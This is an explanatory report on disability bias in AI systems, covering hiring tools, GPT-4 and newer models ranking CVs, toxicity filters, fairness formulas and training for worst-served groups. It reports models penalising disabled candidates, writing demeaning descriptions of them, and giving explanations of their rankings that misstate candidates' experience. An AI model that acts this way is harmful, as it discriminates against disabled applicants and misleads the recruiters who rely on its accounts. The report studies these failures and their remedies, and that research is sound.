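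Suppose applicants take 20 minutes on average to finish an online test, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. A common data-cleaning rule removes anyone more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means anyone who took over 32 minutes. The rule removes a man who went to lunch with the test open, but also a blind woman who took 45 minutes with a screen reader and answered every question correctly. If the developers apply the same rule to the data they use to test their system, their accuracy figures will not show the effect of excluding people like her.

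Keeping a disabled person's record in the training data helps only a little if few other records are like it. Training usually reduces the average error, and correct predictions for five unusual people out of 10,000 barely lower that average. Developers can give rare records extra weight, but Dalal and colleagues found that such corrections remain uncommon in health research on disability.

Deleting the column that records disability does not solve the problem, because other features can act as proxies that reveal disability or stand in for it. A two-year gap in a CV may reflect a long illness, and membership of a Deaf students' association is an even clearer sign of disability.

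A hiring test can itself act as a proxy for disability. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties organisation, asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a hiring test sold by Criteria Corporation. Candidates match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions, which the company presents as a measure of emotional intelligence. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. These are allegations, but the resemblance would matter even if Criteria had no interest in anyone's diagnosis, because an autistic accountant could score badly on the test and still be excellent at accounting.

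### Early language tools and the word "disability"

The first large body of evidence came from two kinds of software that score text. Sentiment models estimate how positive or negative a passage is. Toxicity models, which websites use to filter comments, estimate how likely a passage is to be abusive.

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, found that toxicity and sentiment models both scored sentences less favourably when they mentioned disability. They identified a possible cause in the text that such models learn from, where passages about mental illness mentioned gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction unusually often. A model could learn to associate mental illness with those topics, and a comment filter built on it might hide a post in which someone only says that they have a mental illness.

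In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) built a set of test sentences to measure bias against disabled people and tried it on four sentiment tools and two toxicity models. All six showed statistically significant bias. Businesses could add several of these tools to their products, so one biased model could affect many websites.

### GPT-4 and the disability awards

General-purpose language models have replaced much of this older software, and recruiters have begun to use them to compare CVs. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science.

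They made an enhanced version of the CV by adding four items: a finalist place for a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. Each item named a disability, and together they took up less than 7% of the CV. GPT-4 then ranked the enhanced and plain versions for a research job at a software company, ten times for each disability. The researchers also customised a version of GPT-4 with instructions to avoid ableism (prejudice against disabled people) and to apply principles of inclusion and disability justice. The table shows how often each version of GPT-4 ranked the enhanced CV first.

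| Disability named in the CV | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability", unspecified | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The enhanced CV contained everything in the plain one and more, so a fair reader should always have preferred it, but GPT-4 chose it only a quarter of the time. Glazko and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, so the CV's extra length is unlikely to explain the result.

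GPT-4's explanations suggest how the extra items hurt the CVs' rankings. They mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion 290 times for the enhanced CVs and 113 times for the plain ones, although only one of the four extra items concerned that kind of work. They used the words "research" and "experience" less often for the enhanced CVs, even though the research and experience were the same. One explanation cited less evidence of leadership in the autism CV, which had an additional leadership award. Such explanations are not a reliable account of how the model reached its ranking, but a recruiter who read them would get a false impression of the candidate.

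The experiment used one CV and one job, and ten trials per disability are too few for fine comparisons. GPT-4 was also somewhat inconsistent, declaring a tie in only seven of ten trials when it compared two identical CVs. The results for autism and deafness are too lopsided for this inconsistency to explain, but the difference between two and five wins may mean little.

### Newer models as recruiters

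Job application forms often ask about disability separately from the CV, so that the company can monitor diversity. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested what happens when a language model's input includes the answer. They gave five small models three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One had answered yes to having a disability, another had answered no, and the third had declined to say.

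Across 16 occupations, all five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability, so declining to answer still put candidates at a disadvantage. Two of the models chose the candidate who declined more often than the one who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. One model's output stated that a candidate's "no" suggested "he has built a career without needing accommodations" and that he was probably more confident too.

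This design detects a preference well but is poor at showing how much it matters in real hiring, where candidates also differ in skill and experience. The models had to pick one of three equal candidates, so even a slight preference could decide almost every case.

Wang and colleagues allowed for those differences. They generated candidates with varied qualifications for 177 occupations, stated each one's gender, race and disability status, and had 29 models choose between pairs. Each model made 70,800 choices. A regression separated the effect of disability from the effects of education, experience and skills. Models trained to follow instructions, the kind employers would use, chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical non-disabled ones. They chose women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones.

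Six per cent is far below the 41% gap among human employers, so a disabled applicant might do better with a language model than with a prejudiced manager. But the two figures come from different tasks. Human employers decided whether to reply to a real application, while the models chose between two invented people. A small penalty can also add up if many employers use similar models, because an applicant may meet the same preference at the next company.

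Wang and colleagues' most surprising finding was that alignment, the later training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and respect human norms, increased the disability penalty. In ten comparisons between an aligned model and its earlier version, alignment made the penalty about two and a half times as large, while it increased the advantages for women and Black candidates roughly fivefold. It also made qualifications count for much more in the models' output, so employers could not sensibly avoid the problem by going back to the unaligned versions.

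Alignment also added a penalty for disabled candidates with no work experience. Wang and colleagues compare this to human employers who rely on low expectations of an applicant's group when they know little about the applicant. The CVs in the study showed skills only through past jobs, so candidates without a job history had no way to counter those expectations. This could be a particular problem for disabled people, who may have had trouble getting a first job.

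Newer models are not clearly fairer. The 2026 study tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that some favoured disabled candidates while others disadvantaged them. The experiments since 2024 have used tasks too different for their headline figures to show a trend, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested. An employer who wants to know whether a current model is biased would have to test it on their own vacancies.

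### What models write about disabled candidates

A model can select a disabled candidate and still describe them in demeaning terms, which is a representational harm. Phutane and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, to write conversations between two hiring managers about candidates for teaching or software development jobs. Some candidates had no stated identity. Others were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste.

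The researchers looked for eight kinds of harm, such as treating disabled people as helpless, valuing them mainly as proof of diversity, or calling them inspiring only because they are disabled. At least one appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of those about candidates with no stated identity. Praise could be as stereotyped as criticism. Gemini 2.5 generated this sentence about an autistic developer: "We could be looking at someone who writes bug-free code." A real autistic developer would then have to meet that standard.

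The 99.7% figure depends on a broad definition of harm, which includes the remark that "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else". Phutane and colleagues object that this makes a candidate's competence conditional on technology, but some disabled people might find it a fair point about equipment. The prompts also mentioned the candidate's disability, so it was bound to come up. The comparison between groups is more informative. Demeaning remarks of the three kinds that can apply to any identity rose by 10–51% when the disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste, compared with 6% for men and members of a dominant caste.

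Four widely used moderation tools flagged none of the conversations, missing condescension expressed in polite language. Early toxicity models reacted to harmless mentions of disability. Software can make either mistake when it relies on a sentence's wording rather than its meaning.

### Can language models recognise ableism?

Websites could ask a language model to find ableist comments instead. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) used examples such as "Life is not worth living if you can't walk" and asked for both a rating and an explanation. That comment is easy to recognise, but subtler ones are harder. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on ableism towards autistic people. The models recognised language about autism but often missed the offensive meaning, because they tended to match keywords while human readers considered the speaker and the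 context.

Models can also overestimate ableism. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending (2024)*, GPT-4, Claude and Llama rated comments as more ableist than disabled people did, especially comments that were not ableist. Disabled participants found the models' explanations generic, clinical and judgmental. Keyword matching could explain why models both overestimate and underestimate ableism, since it would flag a harmless sentence about wheelchairs and miss an insult that never mentions disability.

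More recent results for AI explanations are better. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared notes by GPT-4o with notes by disabled people trained for the task. Disabled participants agreed equally with both but preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and accessible in style. The equal agreement suggests that GPT-4o could at least help a writer revise a draft, though a clear style doesn't make its judgements right.

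There is less evidence about models' advice to disabled people. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of three tasks in which bias between groups was negligible in answers to benchmark questions and most pronounced in advice on salary negotiation. If the same is true of disability, a model could show little bias on a benchmark and still advise a disabled person to ask for a lower salary.

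### The Intuit complaint

Biased hiring tools have also led to legal complaints. On 19 March 2025, the legal advocacy organisation Public Justice (2025) announced that it had joined the ACLU and others in a complaint against the software company Intuit and the video interview provider HireVue. They filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who speaks with a deaf accent.

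According to Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, D.K. had worked for Intuit for more than five tax seasons, with good reviews and annual bonuses, when she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. She had to record answers to questions that an interviewer asked on video. New England Biz Law Update (2025), a law blog, reports her claim that Intuit refused her request for human captioning because HireVue's software had subtitles. She says that she then found no subtitles and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her and sent feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

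Her lawyers allege that she could not properly follow the questions and that the software could not properly transcribe or assess her answers. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint was mistaken about the technology, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

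If Friedman is right, the claim about biased AI scoring has no basis, but the claim about missing captions is unaffected. An applicant usually cannot find out what software assessed her, so such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle. No outcome appears to be public.

A larger case may produce more evidence. Applicants claim in a lawsuit that AI tools from Workday, whose human resources software many employers use, discriminate against older, minority and disabled people (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, 2026).

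### How well do the remedies work?

Employers can easily keep the answers to diversity questions away from the model, which doesn't need them to judge a CV. This would deal with the preference that Kamruzzaman and Kim found, but it would not hide a disability that appears elsewhere in the application. Applicants can remove items that reveal a disability, and some of Glazko's team had received advice to do so. However, they then lose credit for an award or scholarship they earned.

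In the GPT-4 experiment, the enhanced CV won more than twice as often when the model was given instructions, but the improvement was statistically significant only for deafness and unspecified disability. The experiment also cannot distinguish fairness from favouritism, because the CV that mentioned disability was always the stronger one. A model that preferred disabled candidates regardless of merit would have had a perfect score. Researchers could check for favouritism by adding pairs in which the disabled candidate was weaker.

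Favouritism is a realistic worry. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job and the company. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The study concerned race and gender, and any bias involving disability might run in a different direction. Still, employers should not assume that a sentence in the prompt will prevent it.

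Better data has worked well where the problem was that disabled people were missing from it. For example, adding recordings of impaired speech greatly reduced the errors of speech recognisers. There is less evidence that better data corrects prejudice. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples used to align Olmo 3, a model with openly available training data. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argued for equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race.

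This imbalance fits the pattern in the hiring results and could well be part of the cause. To confirm this, researchers would have to retrain the model with more examples about disability and repeat the hiring test. Developers would still need to decide what the examples should teach. For race and gender, a model can often follow the rule that identity should make no difference. Wang and colleagues point out that disability is harder because fair treatment may require an accommodation, which a model that ignored disability could not take into account.

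Developers can also correct a model's scores directly. Glazko and colleagues describe a 2023 study of hiring assessments taken by 400,000 people, in which models designed to reduce unequal outcomes did so effectively for candidates who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Those candidates had asked for an accommodation, so the result may not hold for people who did not disclose a disability or who had a different disability.

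Disabled annotators can improve the labels that a model learns from, although they need time to agree on what they are labelling. Phutane and colleagues refined their list of harms with four experts with lived experience of disability. Three of the researchers then labelled sample conversations in several rounds, discussing their differences, and their agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team used these labels as the standard for choosing a large model to label the remaining conversations, then trained a much smaller model on the large model's labels. On 100 test conversations, the small model scored between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the harm, on a measure where 1 means no mistakes. It could therefore catch much of what commercial moderation tools missed, although detecting a demeaning remark does not stop a model from ranking the candidate last.

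### Why an accessible interface does not help

Recruiters use CV-ranking tools, while candidates never see the interface. Designers could apply all seven principles of universal design to such a tool, so that blind and sighted recruiters could use it equally easily, and it would still rank the autistic candidate's CV second.

An accessible application form doesn't change the ranking either. Accurate captions, clear language and a choice between video and text help a deaf applicant apply on equal terms. But the model still receives the same CV, with the same award from a Deaf organisation, and applies the same learned associations. Good captions would have let D.K. follow the questions, but they wouldn't have made any software better at interpreting her answers.

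Accessibility features can add to the data that a biased model uses. If the site records that an applicant turned on captions or took extra time, those records may reveal her disability to a scoring system. The designers would have to keep the records out of the assessment, because improving the captions would not solve this problem.

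## Can standard fairness tests detect unfairness to disabled people?

Standard fairness tests can detect unfairness to disabled people if the testers know which disability group each person belongs to and have enough people in each group, but usually they don't. A test that only compares disabled with non-disabled users can show a small gap even when the system fails half the people in one disability group. Some researchers would rather compare individuals or look for the people a system is most likely to fail, while others think fairness is the wrong thing to test for.

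### Three formulas

Demographic parity requires a system to make favourable decisions at the same rate for each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". Ŷ is the system's decision, where 1 is a favourable one, such as an interview invitation. A is 1 for disabled people and 0 for everyone else. So disabled and non-disabled applicants must be equally likely to get an interview.

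Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, gives the example of a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, and a shortlist of 20. Demographic parity is met if the shortlist includes one disabled person, whichever of the 50 that is. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that an employer could choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still pass this test. This can happen unintentionally when a model has learned from too few members of a group to tell strong candidates from weak ones, as is often the case with disabled applicants.

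Hardt and colleagues proposed a different test, equalised odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Y is the true outcome that the system tries to predict, such as whether an applicant would do the job well (1) or badly (0), and lowercase y stands for either value. Among good candidates, disabled and non-disabled people must have the same chance of an interview, and the same must hold among poor candidates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to good candidates. A perfectly accurate system passes both versions, but it fails demographic parity if one group has a larger share of good candidates.

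An employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done, so Y is often a past hiring decision or a manager's rating, with whatever prejudice it contains. A model that reproduced those judgements exactly would pass equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues also proved that tests that use only the decision, the outcome and the group cannot always distinguish a fair system from an unfair one, because different causes can produce the same figures.

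Individual fairness has no groups in its formula. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is how much they differ in ways that matter for the task, from 0 (not at all) to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities the system gives person x, such as a 70% chance of an interview and a 30% chance of rejection. D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. If two applicants differ by 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

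A speech recogniser has no favourable decision to hand out, so testers usually compare its error rates between groups.

### Why disability is hard to record as a yes or no

Group tests need a value of A for every person. But disability takes many forms and degrees, and one person can have several disabilities. Disability also changes over time. Someone with multiple sclerosis may type easily in March and hardly at all in May, so a value that was right when the developers collected the data may be wrong when the system makes its decision.

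Disability also depends on the setting. Trewin and colleagues point out that an inaccessible online testing website does not disadvantage wheelchair users, but may prevent people who rely on assistive technology or a keyboard from finishing the test. A diversity form would put both groups in the same category.

Discrimination by employers gives many people good reason not to disclose a disability. Trewin also mentions students who sued the American testing organisation ACT for revealing their disabilities to colleges. Other people don't consider themselves disabled, including some Deaf people who regard deafness as a culture.

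### How pooling hides a large gap

Suppose 10,000 people each give a voice assistant one command. (The figures are invented.)

| Group | Users | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Disabilities that do not affect speech | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Speech impairments | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All disabled users | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |

A tester who compares all disabled users with non-disabled users finds a gap of 4.5 percentage points, which might not seem urgent. But the gap between people with speech impairments and everyone else is 45 points. The first gap is ten times smaller because people with speech impairments are only a tenth of the disabled users.

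If some people do not disclose their disabilities, the gap shrinks further. Suppose half the people with speech impairments say they have no disability, while all the other disabled users disclose theirs. The error rate is then 7.4% for the recorded disabled group and 5.2% for everyone else, a gap of about two points, even though the assistant still fails half the people with speech impairments.

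### Why separate groups are often too small

The tester could avoid pooling by testing people with speech impairments separately. Suppose she recruits 20 of them, and the assistant misunderstands ten. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.22

where 0.5 is the error rate and 20 is the number of people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Even 28% is far above 5%, so this small test is enough to show that something is wrong. But it would be a poor way to find out whether the next version is better. To halve the margin, the tester would need four times as many people, or 80 of the 100 users with speech impairments.

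Smaller problems are easy to miss. If a group's true error rate were 10%, twice the normal rate, the tester would expect two errors among 20 people. But the tester would also see two or more errors about a quarter of the time if the group's rate were the normal 5%.

Recording more speech from the same people helps less than recruiting new people. Alsayegh and Masood had only four speakers with severe dysarthria, with between 20 and 91 utterances from each. More utterances would have made the error rates for those four more precise, but the four differed so much from one another that this would have revealed little about a fifth person.

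According to Trewin, testing every disability group separately is impractical because there will rarely be enough people or detailed enough information. It also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester who made 40 comparisons would find about two "significant" gaps on average even if the system treated every group alike.

### The case for comparing individuals

For systems that allocate jobs, loans and other opportunities, Trewin and colleagues prefer individual fairness to group fairness. In their example, a lender has data showing that disabled people are more likely to be unemployed. Even if that is true, the lender would be unfair to treat an employed disabled applicant like an unemployed one because of her disability. They think individual fairness is closer to most people's idea of fairness and to anti-discrimination law.

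Trewin explains that an auditor can also test individual fairness without knowing who is disabled, by checking whether applicants with similar experience and test scores get similar results. Applicants don't have to disclose a disability, and it doesn't matter how few people share it.

Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the measure of how similar people are is one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They want the measure to be public and open to discussion, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) warns that people must define similarity to suit the context, and that their definition can introduce bias.

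For example, suppose two applicants know the same amount, but the sighted one scores 80 on an online test and the blind one scores 60 because her screen reader could not read several graphs. If d depends on test scores, the two applicants are not similar, and the formula allows the employer to treat them differently. Trewin recommends leaving out measures that disability affects, such as the time taken, but here the barrier has affected the score itself. Individual fairness therefore requires information about disability in this case, because to recognise the two as similar, the employer would have to know about the screen reader and estimate what the blind applicant would have scored on an accessible test.

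Passing the test also guarantees little by itself. A system that rejects everyone satisfies the formula, as does one that chooses people by lottery.

### Audits built around outliers

Trewin and colleagues also recommend audits that begin with particular outliers. Put together, their advice gives roughly this procedure:

1. Before building the system, the team works out who might be an outlier for this application. For a speech recogniser, it could be someone who stutters. For a health tool that uses height, it could be a person of short stature. For an identity check that uses fingerprints, it could be someone without fingers.
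2. The team involves such people in planning the system as well as in testing it.
3. Together they write test cases and agree on the expected result of each.
4. Testers try the cases on both the interface and the model, and document the failures that the team cannot fix.
5. After launch, the team repeats the tests when the system changes. A human can override the system for people whom it handles unreliably.

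A hiring audit might include two sets of answers that differ only in the time taken. If speed is irrelevant to the job but the scores differ, the testers have found a fault without needing a large sample.

This kind of audit avoids the small-sample problem because it tests only whether a system fails in a particular case. It therefore cannot measure how common a failure is or show whether a fix has helped most of the people affected. Its value also depends on which cases it includes. A company could choose easy cases and advertise the result, or overlook someone by mistake.

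### Treviranus and the backwards wheelchair

In *We Count*, a talk to a workshop on machine learning and the web, Treviranus describes a 2015 test of several machine learning models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. Treviranus gave the models a simulated case based on a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. All of them would have driven on and run her over. The developers told Treviranus to come back when the models had learned from more data about wheelchair users. The new data showed people in wheelchairs moving forwards, and when Treviranus tested the models again, they made the same decision "with greater confidence".

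Treviranus uses the story to argue that the problem lies in statistical decision-making itself. If everybody's needs were plotted as dots, about 80% would cluster in the middle, and the rest would be scattered far from the middle and from one another. Predictions are accurate in the middle, less accurate further out and wrong at the edges. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, Treviranus (2024) argues that the machine would still favor the average even with "full and fair proportional representation" of disabled people in the data. University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average* applies the same criticism to the systems that certify AI as ethical, because they also rely on statistics and can dismiss harm to outliers as insignificant.

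For example, suppose one wheelchair user in 1,000 travels backwards. In representative data on 1,000 wheelchair users, 999 face the way they are going, so a model that always predicts forward movement is right 99.9% of the time. Ten times as much data would have the same proportion and could make the model more confident.

The vehicle test is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Treviranus does not name the models or give any data, and the first test took place more than ten years ago. The disability rights organisation DREDF retells the story in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs* and describes this kind of evidence as anecdotal. Zhang (2021) reported in *X-World* that disabled people were absent from large-scale driving data, and that dangerous combinations, such as a wheelchair user crossing at night in poor visibility, were rarer still. This supports the more familiar complaint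 that disabled people are missing from the data, but it doesn't show that including them would fail to help.

Developers can also give a group more than its proportional share of the data, as they did with the recordings of impaired speech that improved speech recognisers. The claim that the machine will favour the average is therefore too strong, at least for groups large enough to supply the extra data.

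### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error:

minimise over θ: E[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

In this formula, x is an input, such as a recording, and y is the correct answer. θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and ℓ, the loss, measures how wrong the model's answer is. E means the average over the training data. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which aims to reduce disparities between languages in speech recognition, contrasts this with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

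minimise over θ: the largest E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)] among all groups g

E_g is the average within group g, so the aim is to minimize the worst-served group's average loss. Training alternates between giving more weight to groups with high losses and adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose the developers of the voice assistant could replace it with a model that makes errors on 20% of commands from people with speech impairments and 6% of everyone else's. The new model would make 614 errors among the 10,000 users, compared with 545 for the old one. Ordinary training would favour the old model because its average error rate is lower. Group DRO would favour the new one because the error rate for its worst-served group is 20% instead of 50%.

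Group DRO needs to know who belongs to each group, but in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) developed a version that does not. They were concerned that unfairness can grow over time. For example, people whom a speech recogniser misunderstands may stop using it, and the company then retrains it on data from those who stay. Their method trains the model for the worst case among many possible mixtures of users, which gives more weight to people with high losses, whatever group they belong to. In a test of text autocompletion, it made minority users more satisfied on average than ordinary training did.

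The method can guarantee a limit on every group's average loss, but developers have to specify how small the smallest group might be. If that group makes up a share α of all users, they must allow for mixtures of users that differ from the real one by up to (1/α − 1)² on the researchers' scale. This is 81 for a group of 10%, 9,801 for a group of 1%, and nearly 100 million for one person in 10,000. The guarantee becomes looser as the group gets smaller, because developers have to train the model for more extreme mixtures.

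*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) uses a simpler limit. If every group contains at least 1% of 10,000 training examples, no group's average loss can exceed the average of the 100 highest losses. Developers can protect every group of at least that size by reducing that average, without knowing what the group's members have in common. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) instead uses a second network to look for examples that the model handles badly and raise their weight.

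These methods answer much of Treviranus's argument, because they show that developers do not have to train a model to serve the average. But they may not help the woman who travels backwards. If the training data contain nobody like her, the methods have no loss to weight more heavily. If the data do include her, hers is a single record among those with the highest losses, alongside mislabelled recordings, and a method that gives her record more weight will give those mistakes more weight too.

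An automated vehicle could instead slow down for anything unlike its training data. This is sensible, but it works only if the software detects that the situation is unusual, and the models in Treviranus's second test were more confident than before.

Treviranus has also experimented with changing what models learn. The "lawnmower of justice" cuts off the top of the bell curve, so that a model learns less from people who resemble everyone else and more from people at the edges. Treviranus says that systems that give more weight to the edges respond better to the unexpected, but gives no figures. The lawnmower is still a statistical method, which suggests that the objection is to the goals developers set rather than to statistics.

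### Two kinds of correction

When a test finds a gap between groups, developers can use disability data to correct it. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, distinguish methods that use the data only during development from methods that also use it when the system makes a decision.

During development, the team might remove features correlated with disability, or add a constraint that limits how much results differ between groups. Only the people in the development data have to disclose whether they are disabled, because the finished system does not ask new applicants. However, removing features usually makes the model less accurate.

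This approach can also help the wrong people. Suppose a hiring model must select more disabled applicants but is not given applicants' disability status. It might learn to favour applicants with gaps in employment, because disabled applicants have them more often. This would help a non-disabled applicant who spent two years travelling but not a disabled applicant with no gap.

A system that uses disability data at decision time can avoid this. Hardt and colleagues' method, for example, allows a different pass mark for each group. If an inaccessible test lowers screen-reader users' scores by ten points on average, an employer could pass them at 60 and everyone else at 70. According to Binns and Kirkham, such corrections balance accuracy and equality better, and they keep the ranking within each group. But applicants have to disclose a disability to get the adjustment, and the law may restrict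 how the employer uses that information.

The ten-point adjustment is itself based on an average, so it would be too small for someone whose screen reader failed on half the questions and unnecessary for someone whose screen reader worked perfectly. Making the test accessible would be better for both.

Either correction needs data on enough disabled people. Philippa Duell-Piening, in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), thinks representative data may be practically impossible for some groups, because they are small and varied, their members are easy to identify, and people have a right not to disclose a disability. She also worries that relying on such data gives organisations no incentive to change their practices. Binns and Kirkham share some of these doubts, but think corrections could reduce harm where there is enough data, good privacy protection and other action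 against discrimination. A large employer might meet those conditions for blind applicants, but probably not for people with a very rare condition.

### Fair results from an unjust system

In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes (2019) object to making fairness the goal. They say that fairness tests mostly check whether cases that differ only in disability get the same outcome, and that developers treat any gap as a fault to fix with better data. This approach leaves in place the institutions and attitudes that put disabled people at a disadvantage. Drawing on Anna Lauren Hoffmann's work, they add that fairness usually deals with one trait at a time, although many people face several kinds of discrimination together.

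One of Bennett and Keyes's examples is software that diagnoses autism from children's facial expressions and behaviour. It learns from children who already have a diagnosis, so it may miss girls and children from ethnic minorities, whom doctors diagnose less often. More varied data could correct this. But Bennett and Keyes think that even a system that was equally accurate for all these children would strengthen psychiatrists' power to decide who is autistic and reduce the weight given to what patients say about themselves. They also question whether an earlier diagnosis is always better, since the label can lead to stigma and harmful treatment.

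Their other example is computer vision for blind people. Object recognition often fails on household items from poorer and non-Western homes, so better data would make it more useful to blind people in those homes. But better data would not stop anyone from using the same technology for surveillance. Bennett and Keyes fear that the technology's benefits to blind people could become an argument for surveillance, and that people who object might face criticism for opposing accessibility.

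They importantly concede that fairness is "an improvement over inaction". A girl who needs a diagnosis to get support at school would benefit from a system that recognised autism in girls, even if psychiatrists kept all their power. It would be hard to justify making her wait until the whole system was just.

Another reply is that fairness tests have a narrower purpose. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates the fairness of a procedure from distributive justice, which concerns who ends up with what. Suppose a benefits office uses software that wrongly flags 3% of honest disabled claimants for fraud and 3% of other honest claimants. The software passes a test of equal false alarm rates, which is worth knowing, but the test does not show whether the benefits are high enough to live on or whether the office should use such software at all.

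Bennett and Keyes could respond that in practice nobody may address those larger questions. An office with a good test result can easily answer its critics, and the developers have no reason to look further.

Trewin and colleagues recommend asking some of the larger questions before development begins, including whether the AI only gives advice or has authority over people, what responsibilities humans might give up to it, and who is accountable. They also want disabled people to take part from the start. Autistic people who joined the diagnosis project at that stage could argue against building the software, while those who joined only to test it could do little more than make it more accurate.

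## What happens when a system infers a disability?

A system that infers a disability can adapt to people without their having to ask. But it can expose a disability that someone chose not to mention, or treat a non-disabled person as disabled. Universal design avoids both risks because nobody has to disclose anything. Personalised AI, however, often works better the more information it has about its user, so developers have a reason to guess what people have not told them.

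Many disabled people want this personalisation. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about AI assistants for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, and seven welcomed an assistant that carried information about their disability or body from one conversation to the next. A blind participant said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." Settings menus are not always a good alternative. In *AI Data-Driven Personalisation and Disability Inclusion*, Wald (2021) calculated that an iPhone has as many combinations of accessibility settings as there are atoms in the known universe, and suggested starting each person with settings inferred from people with similar disabilities.

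### Clues in typing, pointing, speech and shopping

Software can record how long a typist holds down each key and how long they take to reach the next one. Parkinson's disease can change both. Researchers describe a detector's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* (2022), Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of typing and combined the results of 25. The pooled sensitivity was 86% and the pooled specificity 83% for Parkinson's disease, and 85% and 82% for mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease. But many of the studies were small, including one with 11 patients and 12 healthy people.

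Accuracy can also drop outside the clinic. *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* reports a sensitivity of at least 92% and a specificity of at least 95%, using fewer than 400 words of typing from each of 103 people, 32 of whom had mild Parkinson's. *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology*, which covers Parkinson's disease, reports that a different method had a sensitivity of only 73% and a specificity of only 69% when people typed at home.

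Mouse movements can also reveal a disability. *Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection* (Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues, 2019) describes a mouse test lasting a few minutes, taken by 95 people with ataxia (poor coordination of movement), 46 with parkinsonism and 29 healthy people. The test detected 93% of the people with ataxia and 91% of those with parkinsonism, with a specificity of about 90% or more. However, the average age was 26 in the healthy group and 66 in the parkinsonism group. The researchers adjusted for age but acknowledged that the difference may have inflated the results.

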